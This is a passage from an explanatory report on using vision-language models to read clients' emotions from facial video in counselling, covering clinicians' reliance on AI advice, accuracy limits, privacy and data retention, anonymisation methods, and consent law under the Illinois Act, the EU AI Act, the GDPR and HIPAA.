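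In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a decision closer to mental health by asking 21 clinicians to diagnose autism from written records, with and without software that highlighted relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. Trainees were right 69% of the time when the software was right and never when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right 56% of the time when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong. These figures are not decisive, because the published percentages imply that trainees made only four decisions with wrong advice and trained clinicians only six.

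People sometimes follow the software even when they distrust it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The same paper cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice overall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

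Therapists may defer to AI more or less than radiologists do. *SimClinician* (2025), which describes a simulator for studying how psychologists work with AI, says that researchers have paid little attention to when clinicians override or defer to assessments that combine speech, words and expressions. Unlike radiologists, therapists can ask the client whether a label is right. But if they don't ask, they may never learn that it was wrong, whereas a biopsy can reveal a mistake about a mammogram.

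Explanations may not protect people from misreadings either, because models can invent the evidence. *EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models with pairs of yes-or-no questions. One question in each pair contained a false claim, for instance about a person's expression or tone of voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered both questions correctly for 45% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Models also did better on questions about the psychology of emotion than on recognising emotions in pictures, sound and text. A therapist might find a wrong label more convincing if the model also described a frown that never happened.

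### What the face adds to the words

Face input could reveal distress that a client leaves out of her messages. A chatbot that received only the words from Tahir and colleagues' sessions could not have noticed that a client looked more upset than she admitted. The face matters most when a person cannot speak or type, as with pain assessment in dementia care.

A person's face may show nothing even when they are uncomfortable. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025) analysed a ride with hard braking and a crossing pedestrian, the condition that caused the most discomfort. The classifier labelled 15 of 24 people neutral throughout. Only one person showed the same recognisable emotion when the event was repeated. The researchers had already excluded some people because glasses, a downward gaze or skin tone kept the classifier from detecting their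 expressions reliably. A car ride is different from counselling, but a distressed client may also keep a still face, look down or wear glasses.

The benefit of adding a camera depends on how many distressed clients it detects that text analysis misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients are in distress, and software that uses only text detects 70 of them and raises 45 false alarms. Adding face software that detects 80% of distressed clients and raises false alarms for 10% of the others could find 24 of the 30 missed clients, but it would also raise about 86 more false alarms. This assumes that clients who hide distress in their words are as likely as other distressed clients to show it on their faces. If they hide it there too, and the face software detects only 20% of them, it would find six more clients and still raise about 86 more false alarms.

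Existing results do not show which of these cases is more realistic. In Chiang and colleagues' depression experiment, adding face measurements to the interview text lowered accuracy with both models. Schmidmaier and colleagues' 200-person trial found no significant gain in perceived empathy, but it did not measure whether the chatbot detected more distress. A direct test would give a chatbot the same conversations with and without video, then use the clients' own accounts to count how many more distressed people it found with video and how many more false alarms it raised.

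## What a recording of a client's face exposes and how it can be protected

A camera that helps a chatbot judge a client's mood also produces pictures of an identifiable person in distress. In a typical design, the app's developer receives these pictures and sends them to the company that runs the VLM. Either company may store them, show them to staff or hand them to a buyer.

### From the app to the model provider

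Clients often have no way to find out which companies hold their data. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 popular Android apps for mental health and life coaching in July and August 2026. Fourteen of the privacy policies disclosed that an outside AI provider processes users' data, but only five named the provider. Of the 21 apps that request access to the camera or microphone, 11 had a policy that left out at least one of those permissions. All but one of the 25 apps contained tracking software that the policy did not name.

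These results do not show that the apps secretly film people, because an app with permission to use the camera may never use it. The researchers could not read the encrypted traffic of 12 of the 20 apps they could use fully. In five apps, they traced a test phrase they had typed to the developer's own servers but could not see where it went next.

If the developer uses one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI receives the next copy. Under its terms for developers, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default to check for abuse. These logs may contain prompts, which could include the client's pictures. Some of OpenAI's interfaces also store whole conversations until the developer deletes them, so a client who deletes a chat in the app may still need the developer to delete OpenAI's copy.

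Videra Health's *Privacy Policy* (2019), last updated in December 2025, covers a mental health product that analyses faces. The company collects clients' facial movements and expressions when they use video to communicate with their healthcare provider. It also sends clients' chatbot submissions to an outside AI engine, which the policy does not name. Videra tries to remove identifying details first but does not guarantee success. When it handles data for another organisation, such as a clinic, that organisation's privacy policy may apply instead.

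Some people seek emotional support from general-purpose assistants, which have their own terms for camera video. The table covers the developer terms and Videra's policy, along with Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Voice*.

| Service | How long the company may keep face data | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live, "Keep activity" on | 18 months by default | Only if the user opts in |
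| Gemini Live, "Keep activity" off | 72 hours | No, unless the user sends feedback |
| ChatGPT with live video | 30 days | Only if the user opts in |
| OpenAI's models in another company's app | Up to 30 days in abuse logs by default | Only if the developer opts in |
| Videra Health | Up to 7 years after the account closes | Not specified, but it may use anonymised data for research and to improve the app |

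These periods have exceptions, such as for legal or security needs. The ChatGPT row will be out of date after December 11, 2026, when OpenAI plans to replace the voice mode that accepts live video with one that accepts photographs but not video.

### Staff review and training

Google and OpenAI protect photographs less than live video by default. If a client uploads a selfie to Gemini with "Keep activity" on, Google may use the photo to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers. Google requires a separate opt-in to use video from a live conversation this way. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. A client who sends one picture to show how tired she looks could therefore contribute more to training than a client who spends an hour on camera.

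A limited number of OpenAI employees and contractors may also view users' content to investigate abuse, answer support requests or handle legal matters. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and keeps reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes her history. Removing the account name protects a typed message much better than a video, because the video still shows the user's face.

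Training a model on a recording creates another copy that is harder to delete. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) reviews research in which attackers determined whether a particular person's data was in a training set, or extracted parts of that data from the finished model. Unusual examples are the most vulnerable. Collections of therapy recordings are typically small, so a larger share of their examples are unusual.

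### When a company is sold, fails or is breached

Videra's policy allows the company to share personal data in a merger, sale or bankruptcy. Videra promises clients notice and a chance to refuse if it shares their data in ways the policy does not list, but that promise does not cover these three cases because the policy lists them.

When a company fails, the personal data it holds can be sold. The genetic testing company 23andMe held the genetic data of millions of customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. More than two dozen American states objected in court to a sale of that data without each customer's consent. In June 2025, a bankruptcy court approved the sale to a nonprofit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of the company's founders.

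The 23andMe sale involved genetic data, but a counselling company that had stored video of its clients' faces could try to sell it in the same way. 23andMe let customers delete their data before the sale, but this helps only people who hear about a sale in time.

Some apps disappear with less notice. Earkick, a mental health app with more than 250,000 users, disappeared from the App Store in April 2026 while Common Sense Media (2026) was testing it. Removing an app from a store does not delete the data its developer already holds.

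A breach can expose clients even if the company intends to protect them. In 2018, criminals stole the patient database of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and in 2020 they demanded a ransom. Georgiou and colleagues report that Vastaamo refused and the records of 36,000 patients became public. The criminals also extorted many of the patients, and a few patients took their own lives. Those records were written, but with video, an extortionist could show a client's family the session or use her face and voice to make a deepfake, a fabricated recording of her.

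### What a face video contains besides emotion

Anyone who knows a client can recognise her in a video, and software can estimate her age, sex and ethnicity from it. Deleting the video but keeping the measurements software took from it does not fully protect her. Mandal and colleagues warn that attackers can infer a person's age and sex from such measurements.

A video can also show signs of illness. Videra Health's *Research & Validation* reports an AUC of 0.87 to 0.92 for a model that detects tardive dyskinesia from video, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Antipsychotic drugs can cause this disorder, so a positive result could reveal a client's medication and suggest a diagnosis. Depression seems harder to detect, since the better GPT-4o method in Basílio and colleagues' selfie study missed almost half of the positive cases. But an insurer or employer might act on a prediction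 of depression even if it was wrong.

The background of a recording may reveal as much as the client's face. Suppose a client video chats with a chatbot from her kitchen, with a prescription box on the counter and a school calendar on the wall, and her partner walks past. The video contains clues to her health, her child's school and the identity of her partner, who never agreed to appear. Google asks users to get permission before recording other people in a live chat, but a client in distress may not think to ask.

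VLMs make stored video more revealing because, unlike emotion classifiers, they can answer new questions about it. Someone who obtained the video years later could ask a VLM whether the client looked ill or which street was visible through the window. A better model might also extract details that no software could read when the client made the recording.

### How well VLMs match faces

In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) tested nine open VLMs with between two and eight billion parameters on face verification, the task of deciding whether two sets of pictures show the same person. They gave each model two face images and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that both showed the same person. When there were several images of a person, they averaged the scores for all the pairs. They excluded one model because it gave only two different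 scores.

The researchers reported the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model wrongly matches different people as often as it fails to match the same person. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The table shows four of the eight remaining models. IJB-C and RFW are standard test collections whose sets average about 20 and 4 images, respectively.

| Model | IJB-C, all | RFW, all | RFW, African | RFW, Asian |
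|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 29.5% | 35.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% | 39.6% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% | 40.9% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 50.4% | 53.3% | 50.0% |

FaceLLM-8B has special training on faces, while the others are general models. All of them did much better on IJB-C, which Öztürk and colleagues attribute to the larger number of images per person. A counselling video also supplies many frames, so a client could be easier to identify from a video than from a single photograph. The extra frames would help less if they all came from one session, with the same light and camera angle.

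The consequences of an 8.5% error rate depend on how many people the client might be. At a stricter threshold, which wrongly matches 1% of pairs of different people, Qwen2-VL-7B still recognised 60% of true matches on IJB-C. If somebody compared a leaked video with 10,000 photographs, that threshold would produce about 100 false matches, too many to be useful. If an employer compared it with photographs of ten employees, none of whom was the client, the chance of any false match would be only about 10%. A model like this could therefore help someone confirm a suspicion if they had enough pictures of each person. On RFW, however, the same model recognised only 0.5% of true matches at the 1% false-match rate.

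In RFW, all eight models had their highest error rate on African faces, but in IJB-C five of them did worst on Caucasian faces. Error rates for men and women, which could be compared only in IJB-C, differed by at most four percentage points. A false match can harm someone who never had counselling, and the rate of false matches varied widely between ethnic groups. The published figures for FaceLLM-8B imply that, at one shared threshold on RFW, it wrongly matched about 13% of pairs of different people in one ethnic group and about 61% in another.

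The models' weak results give clients little protection, because a person who wanted to identify a client would probably use dedicated face recognition software instead. Öztürk and colleagues conclude that none of the models they tested approaches the accuracy of that software. They did not test any large commercial VLM, which might do better.

### Why counselling raises the stakes

People tell a counsellor things they may not have told their families. An expert interviewed for The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) said the stigma of mental illness can affect a person's job, security clearance, immigration case or custody of a child. The article is about audio recordings, but seeing a face makes it easier to identify the speaker. A transcript without names might protect a client who avoids identifying details, but a video of the same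 session would not.

Clients' dependence on the helper can also undermine consent. If a chatbot is the only support available at night, a client may turn on the camera because she fears losing that support. She can't replace her face as she could a stolen bank card, so the recording could still identify her decades later, when she has recovered and has a different job.

There is little direct evidence on whether a camera makes clients disclose less. Mandal and colleagues report that many patients are reluctant to let researchers record their therapy sessions because the privacy guarantees are too weak. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which members of the military were less likely to seek treatment if they believed commanding officers could see their data. All About Cookies retells an NPR interview with a woman who realised halfway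 through a session that her therapist's iPad was taking the notes. She felt this had compromised her privacy and never went back.

These accounts concern recording and record-keeping in general, so they do not show what effect a camera alone has. The woman in the interview may also have objected mainly to not being warned. In Schmidmaier and colleagues' trial, merely having a camera on hardly changed how empathetic people found the chatbot, but a client can find a chatbot empathetic and still hold something back. A better test would randomly assign clients to have the camera on or off and compare how much they revealed about the same sensitive topics.

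### Sending movements instead of pictures

The phone can convert each frame into blendshape scores or action units and send only those numbers. This hides the room, other people, skin colour and most of what makes the face recognisable. Schmidmaier and colleagues used 52 blendshape scores per face, whereas a colour picture of the size that LLaVA-1.5 uses contains 338,688 numbers (336 × 336 × 3).

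Blendshape scores still describe how the client's face moved. A smile that is much stronger on one side could indicate facial palsy, and very little movement could indicate Parkinson's disease or severe depression. The app usually links the scores to an account, so the developer holds a record of a named person's expressions. Mandal and colleagues note that attackers can reconstruct a face from facial landmarks. Blendshape scores contain less information about the shape of a face than landmarks do, but developers should not assume that the scores are anonymous.

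GPT-4o labelled about 36% of faces correctly from blendshapes and 87% from photographs, so the loss of accuracy can be severe. A model trained on blendshapes might do better than GPT-4o, which received them as text. But training could not restore details that the scores leave out, or correct scores calculated from misplaced landmarks, which are more common on the faces of people with dementia.

### Altering the face

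Cropping the picture to the face, as Schmidmaier and colleagues did, is the simplest alteration. It removes most of the room and should reduce accuracy only slightly. Hiding the person's identity is harder, because a model needs some of the features that identify the person to recognise the expression.

Hui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Privacy Protection Meets Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this trade-off with GPT-4V. They trained a network, called an anonymizer, to alter pictures before they leave the user's control. The researchers could not look inside GPT-4V, so they had to estimate how each change to the anonymizer affected its answers. They shifted the anonymizer's settings θ slightly in a random direction Δ, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compared GPT-4V's errors L:

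estimated slope = [L(θ + cΔ) − L(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔ)

Here c sets the size of the shift. The estimate is noisy, so the researchers combined it with the most informative estimates from earlier steps. They used a second network to check the altered pictures for private attributes, such as the face and skin colour. Training had two goals, fewer errors and less leakage, and each step focused mainly on the one further from its target.

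| Alteration | Actions GPT-4V recognised | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 64.4 |
| Weak blur | 63.1% | 63.5 |
| Strong blur | 61.7% | 55.9 |
| Lower resolution | 61.5% | 57.2 |
| Blacked-out regions | 62.4% | 56.4 |
| Trained anonymizer | 67.1% | 54.9 |

The leakage score measures how well the second network detected private attributes, so lower is better, though guessing alone would score above zero. Weak blur reduced accuracy by 7.3 points and leakage by only 0.9. The trained anonymizer did better, reducing accuracy by 3.3 points and leakage by 9.5, but much of the private information remained detectable.

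The accuracy figures are for recognising actions in videos, not emotions. A model can often recognise tennis from a racket and a court when the face is blurred, but it needs the mouth and eyes to recognise a forced smile. The same alterations would therefore probably reduce accuracy more in counselling. Blacking out the whole face would remove the expression.

Other tools are designed to change a person's appearance but keep the expression, for example by redrawing the face in an artistic style. Mandal and colleagues report that software can still recognise emotion after such changes, but can also still estimate age and sex. Some tools that disguise faces may fail against face recognition software that adapts to them, and some may work less well for certain demographic groups.

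### Processing on the device

If the model runs on the client's phone, the video can stay there too. Keeping it there hides it from the developer, the model provider and their staff, and leaves no video on their servers to be stolen or sold. Anyone who can unlock the phone, such as a controlling partner, could still find whatever the app stores there. The app could also send the emotion label or the conversation to a server even if the video stays on the phone.

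The main constraint on running a model on a phone is the model's size. Developers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, so a model with three billion parameters needs at least 1.5 gigabytes of memory. Bandara and colleagues note that many current phones have 6 to 12 gigabytes and can generate 5 to 15 tokens a second with models of about this size, so an 80-token reply would take between 5 and 16 seconds.

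Bandara and colleagues put three such models on a phone to support psychiatric diagnosis, and report accuracy comparable to their earlier server-based system. Their app uses only text, so the best guide for faces is Tae and colleagues' test with generated portraits. Qwen3-VL-4B, a model close to phone size, labelled 80.6% of the portraits correctly across the three ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which runs on Google's servers, scored 87.4%, and GPT-4o mini scored 80.7%.

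Replacing Gemini with the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B would therefore lower accuracy by about seven points, while replacing GPT-4o mini would hardly lower it. Qwen3-VL-4B also had the largest gap between ethnic groups, so the loss would mainly affect clients from some of those groups. These tests did not run the model on a phone, and compressing it could lower its accuracy further.

### Deleting at once

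A company can also have the model process the full picture, then delete the picture immediately. This doesn't make the reply less accurate. Once the picture is deleted, staff can't view it and no one can sell or steal it. But the companies involved still receive a picture of the client's face, and she has to trust them to delete it.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement of this kind for approved developers. OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, but it does keep images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. A person could see an innocent picture of a child if the software flagged it. Encrypted intermediate results may also remain on OpenAI's machines for up to 24 hours.

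The promise covers only OpenAI's copy, so the counselling app may keep its own for years. A new OpenAI safety system could add to what the app's developer stores. The system checks for misuse across related requests, and a developer who uses it with zero retention must keep the content in storage they control.

Immediate deletion also makes the software's mistakes harder to find. If a client complains that the chatbot called her angry when she was frightened, nobody can check the video, and the developer can't use past sessions to compare error rates for older and younger clients. The developer could test the software on volunteers who have agreed to be recorded and have reported how they felt, and still delete everyone else's video.

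## Consent and the law on reading emotions in counselling

In Illinois, a psychologist may not let software detect a client's emotions, even if the client agrees. In most settings in the European Union, a psychologist may use such software but must tell the client. Many American consumer apps are subject to neither rule. Both laws address the problem that a person who needs help may not be in a position to refuse the software.

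### What valid consent requires

Consent is valid only if the client understands what she is agreeing to, agrees freely through a clear act, and can withdraw her consent later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025) defines consent strictly and requires a specific written agreement that the client can revoke. Accepting broad terms of use or closing a pop-up does not count. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has similar requirements and adds that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

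A client might let a chatbot use her expression but not want the company to keep the video or train a model on it, so she needs a separate choice about each. She also needs to know who receives the pictures and how often the software is wrong about people like her. But many privacy policies do not name the outside AI provider, and VLMs' error rates for some groups, such as older adults, are unknown.

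A client isn't free to refuse if refusing ends the session, lengthens her wait or gets her worse service. Under the GDPR, consent is suspect when a company makes a service depend on data that the service does not need. A chatbot company would struggle to show that it needs the camera unless the client cannot speak or type. Users found Schmidmaier and colleagues' chatbot about as empathetic without a camera as with one.

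A client in crisis may be unable to weigh whether to consent. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. Someone having a panic attack, for example, may be unable to weigh a seven-year retention period. But distress alone does not remove capacity, and a developer who assumed it did would take the choice away from many people who can make it. A chatbot could instead keep the camera off by default, ask about turning it on when the client is calm, and let the client delete a recording made during a crisis.

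When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's consent for children under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13. American federal law requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information, including video, from a child under 13. But a child may be seeking help because of a parent, so the GDPR's preamble advises against requiring parental consent for counselling offered directly to a child. This makes it easier for a child to get help, but it may leave a 12-year-old to decide alone about a video that could identify her for decades. A service could offer her text counselling without a parent's consent and keep the camera off.

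A person with dementia may be able to consent on some days and not on others. A relative or legal representative can consent on the person's behalf. But the person may forget that the camera is there, so a form signed on admission to a care home is not enough. If a resident turns away from the camera or is upset by it, staff should treat that as a refusal.

### The Illinois ban

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Act on August 1, 2025, and it took effect immediately. The Act bars licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The ban is not limited to faces, so it seems to cover software that infers sadness from a transcript. A therapist may use AI to prepare notes from a recorded session if the client consents in writing, but the Act has no consent exception for detecting emotions.

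The ban applies to psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists and several other licensed groups, including music therapists. It does not appear to apply to psychiatrists, because the definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. However, another clause allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy. Read literally, that clause would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

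The Act also bars anyone, including companies, from providing or advertising therapy to the public in Illinois, including through online AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. After a hearing, the state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, with the amount depending partly on the harm done. The Act does not give clients a right to sue.

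The Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and do not claim to offer therapy. Suppose a company sells a chatbot as "a friend who notices when you're down" and uses the camera to judge the user's mood. The emotion ban does not bind the company, because it is not a licensed professional. It would break the law only if its product counted as therapy. The Act's definition of therapy includes services meant to "improve" a person's mental health, which could cover this chatbot. But it is unclear whether a chatbot that holds a conversation would be exempt as self-help material. In IDFPR's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), Representative Bob Morgan said that residents would still have access to relaxation and calming apps.

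Utah and Nevada had passed laws on AI and mental health a few months earlier, but neither specifically bans detecting emotions. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale and sharing of users' data. Nevada bars companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care and largely limits professionals to using it for administrative work. In October 2025, California passed a law on companion chatbots that requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts but does not prohibit reading emotions from a face.

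### What the EU counts as emotion recognition

The EU AI Act's definitions, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, cover AI systems whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data means personal data produced by technical processing of a person's body or behaviour, such as facial images. Blendshape scores probably count too, because software calculates them from the face, so sending a chatbot these scores instead of pictures would not take it outside the definition.

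Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, software that infers emotion from how a person types counts as an emotion recognition system, but software that infers it only from what the person writes does not, because text alone is not biometric data. A chatbot that detects despair in the words "I can't go on" is therefore not an emotion recognition system, though it could become one if the developer added a camera.

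The Commission also distinguishes detecting an expression, such as a smile, from inferring that the person is happy, and counts only the inference as emotion recognition. Having one model describe the face and another interpret the description, as Schmidmaier and colleagues' chatbot does, would probably not take a system outside that definition. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under draft guidelines, systems whose joint outputs influence a decision about a person count as a single system.

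Whether an app is covered depends largely on the purpose the provider states in its instructions and advertising. An app that promises to read a client's mood from video is covered, but a general-purpose assistant with a camera may not be, even if people use it for emotional support. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI companions that work through language are not automatically high-risk, but those intended to infer emotions from voice or video calls may be. It makes no difference whether only the user sees the result.

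Pain is a physical state under the AI Act, so pain-recognition devices fall outside the Act's definition of emotion recognition. Depression is less clear. The 2025 guidelines state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but they treat software that detects depression at work as prohibited. Outside workplaces and schools, the difference may matter little for software that screens faces, because the draft guidelines also classify systems as high-risk if they use biometric data to sort people by health.

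### What the EU bans and what it requires

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned inferring emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission justifies the ban on the grounds that employees and students are in a weak position to resist. It interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use must involve a medical device with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements, and go only as far as necessary. Monitoring general wellbeing and detecting burnout or depression do not qualify.

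A university is therefore not allowed to give students a wellbeing chatbot that judges their stress from the camera, though a student could choose to use a similar app at home. The guidelines make this distinction for a language-learning app, which may read emotions if a learner chooses it independently but not if a school requires it. The ban could also affect clinics, because they are workplaces. In another of the Commission's examples, a call centre may analyse its customers' emotions but not its employees'. By the same reasoning, a dashboard for video therapy could analyse the client's face, but a clinic would break the ban if the software also analysed the therapist's.

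Elsewhere, emotion recognition is classed as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The amending regulation, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2026), postponed these rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, which include many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A device that also counts as emotion recognition would probably have to meet the December 2027 date.

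Systems on the market before the high-risk rules apply will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company could launch an emotion-reading chatbot in November 2027 and avoid the rules indefinitely if it left the design alone. But chatbot companies often replace their models, and regulators might treat a new model as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

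The 2026 amendments may make audits easier. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that more developers may now use specially protected data to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. They must first consider other data, such as synthetic data, and must eventually delete the sensitive data. A developer could use this permission to obtain the diagnoses needed to test whether a VLM misreads people with dementia or facial palsy, but the amendments do not require anyone to run such a test.

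The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that the duty to inform people has applied since August 2, 2026, and was not postponed. It falls on the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that uses the system professionally. The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, including children, no later than the first exposure (European Commission, 2026). The notice must be clear and accessible to people with disabilities. For example, a pop-up before a computer game could tell players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

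The AI Act does not require this notice to explain why the system is running, though data protection law may. Informing a client does not make the use lawful. The duty protects her less than a consent requirement would, because a therapist could meet it by showing a sentence on the screen without giving her a way to decline.

### When a face is specially protected

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act allows may still be unlawful under the GDPR. The GDPR treats any picture of an identifiable client as personal data and gives extra protection to some categories of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person.

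Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if its technical processing allows or confirms a person's unique identification. The AI Act's definition omits this condition, as the European Commission notes in a footnote to its 2025 guidelines. If software reads a frown without trying to recognise the client, the data from her face is therefore biometric under the AI Act but probably not under the GDPR. This distinction may not be final, because Recital 14 in the AI Act's preamble advises interpreting the Act's term in light of the GDPR's, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

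Counselling video will usually be protected as health data. The GDPR's definition includes information about health care that reveals something about a person's health, and a recording of a therapy session does that even if the client's expression is neutral. It is less certain whether the definition covers data from a wellbeing app that is not marketed as health care. In 2024, the Court of Justice held that customers' orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed. On that reasoning, a record that someone looked hopeless every night for a month would probably count too, though a single "happy" label from a video game probably would not.

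Under the GDPR, an organisation that handles health data needs a specific legal ground, such as the client's explicit consent. Another ground covers health care provided by people bound by professional secrecy, so the GDPR may not require a hospital to obtain consent, although national medical law may. A consumer chatbot company would usually need explicit consent. The EU is considering changes to the GDPR, but Kowalski reports that these were still proposals in August 2026.

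### Privacy law in the United States

Whether HIPAA, the main American health-privacy law, protects data depends on who holds it. The law covers health insurers, most providers that bill electronically, and contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital that sends video to a VLM provider would normally need a contract requiring the provider to protect the video. But HIPAA allows a hospital to use patient data for treatment without separate permission, so patients have no general right under HIPAA to refuse emotion analysis.

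Most consumer apps fall outside HIPAA because they are not health care providers and do not work for one. If a client showed the same tearful face to a hospital and to a chatbot, HIPAA would protect only the hospital's recording. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead users. In 2023, it required the online counselling company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million after accusing it of sharing users' health information with advertisers despite promising to keep it private. Clients have less protection if a privacy policy openly allows the sharing. Some states have tried to fill the gap with laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023, which covers health and biometric data held by ordinary companies.

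Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 goes further for scans of "face geometry". Before collecting a scan, a company must tell the person in writing why it needs the scan and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. The company may not sell the scan. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation.

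The Illinois law does not cover ordinary photographs, and it may not cover emotion software that measures a face without identifying anyone. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law does not apply to face scans that cannot identify a person. The law also excludes information captured from patients in a health care setting. Consumer chatbots, which HIPAA usually does not cover, are therefore the most likely to need a release under the law.

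### A hospital, a private therapist and a chatbot

Suppose a hospital psychiatrist, a psychologist in private practice and a consumer chatbot all use software that labels emotion from video. The chatbot's maker advertises it as a wellbeing companion that detects how users feel. The table shows how the main rules would probably apply to clients who are not at work or school.

| Rule | Hospital psychiatrist | Private psychologist | Consumer chatbot |
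|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois ban on detecting emotions | Probably does not apply | Applies, even with consent | Does not apply, but the company may not offer therapy |
| HIPAA | Applies | Usually applies | Usually does not apply |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Patient data excluded | Patient data probably excluded | May require a written release |
| EU duty to inform | Applies to the hospital | Applies to the psychologist | Probably applies to the company |
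| GDPR ground for using health data | Health care or explicit consent | Health care or explicit consent | Usually explicit consent |
| EU high-risk rules | From December 2027, or possibly August 2028 for a medical device | From December 2027 | From December 2027 |

In an Illinois hospital, a psychiatrist might be allowed to use the software while a psychologist on the same ward is not. The hospital would have to work out which staff may see the emotion labels. A shared record would make this harder, because a psychologist could open it and find a label the psychiatrist's software had produced.

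The law in the two places differs most for the private psychologist. In Chicago, using the software could cost her up to $10,000 per violation. In Paris, she could use it if she informed her clients and had a valid legal ground under the GDPR, although a client who depends on her may find it hard to object. She should therefore offer the same session without the software, whichever ground she relies on.

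The chatbot has the least human supervision, and its legal treatment in Illinois depends largely on how the company describes it. The description also matters in the EU, where promising that the chatbot will notice how users feel would bring it under the high-risk rules. The European Commission's AI Office would supervise the chatbot if the same company developed both it and the underlying model. Otherwise, national authorities usually would.

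### Should reading emotions in counselling be illegal?

Supporters of a ban can point to the AI Act's preamble, which cites serious doubts about the science and warns of discriminatory results. The EU considered these problems serious enough to ban the technology in workplaces and education, where employees and students have little power to refuse. A client in crisis may have even less power than an employee, and an error could harm her more.

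Illinois officials said little about emotion recognition in making their case for the Act. The department's announcement cites a chatbot that recommended methamphetamine to a fictional former addict, an error that did not involve misreading a face. The announcement also presents the Act as protecting the jobs of mental health workers, and a social workers' association helped develop the Act. The workers' interest in protecting their jobs may help explain why the Act reserves therapy for licensed people, though it does not make the safety argument wrong.

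One objection to a ban is that it also blocks useful tools. The European Commission acknowledges that emotion recognition can have benefits in medical care, and mentions detecting depression and preventing suicide as possible uses. However, existing trials have not shown that a camera finds more clients in distress. The stronger objection is that Illinois bans therapists from using the software but may allow it in a companion app. A therapist could ask the client whether a label is right, while the app has nobody to check. Therapists are still an imperfect safeguard, because they may defer to the software, and a client may find an emotion label more credible when a professional repeats it.

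Regulators could instead approve particular uses after seeing evidence, as the FDA did with PainChek. For emotion recognition, they could require error rates for the clients who would use it, broken down by age, ethnicity and illness. This would keep untested products off the market without ruling out one that worked. But producing that evidence requires research, and the Illinois Act has no exemption for research. A psychologist in Chicago who wanted to test whether the software misses distress in older clients could break the law by running the study.
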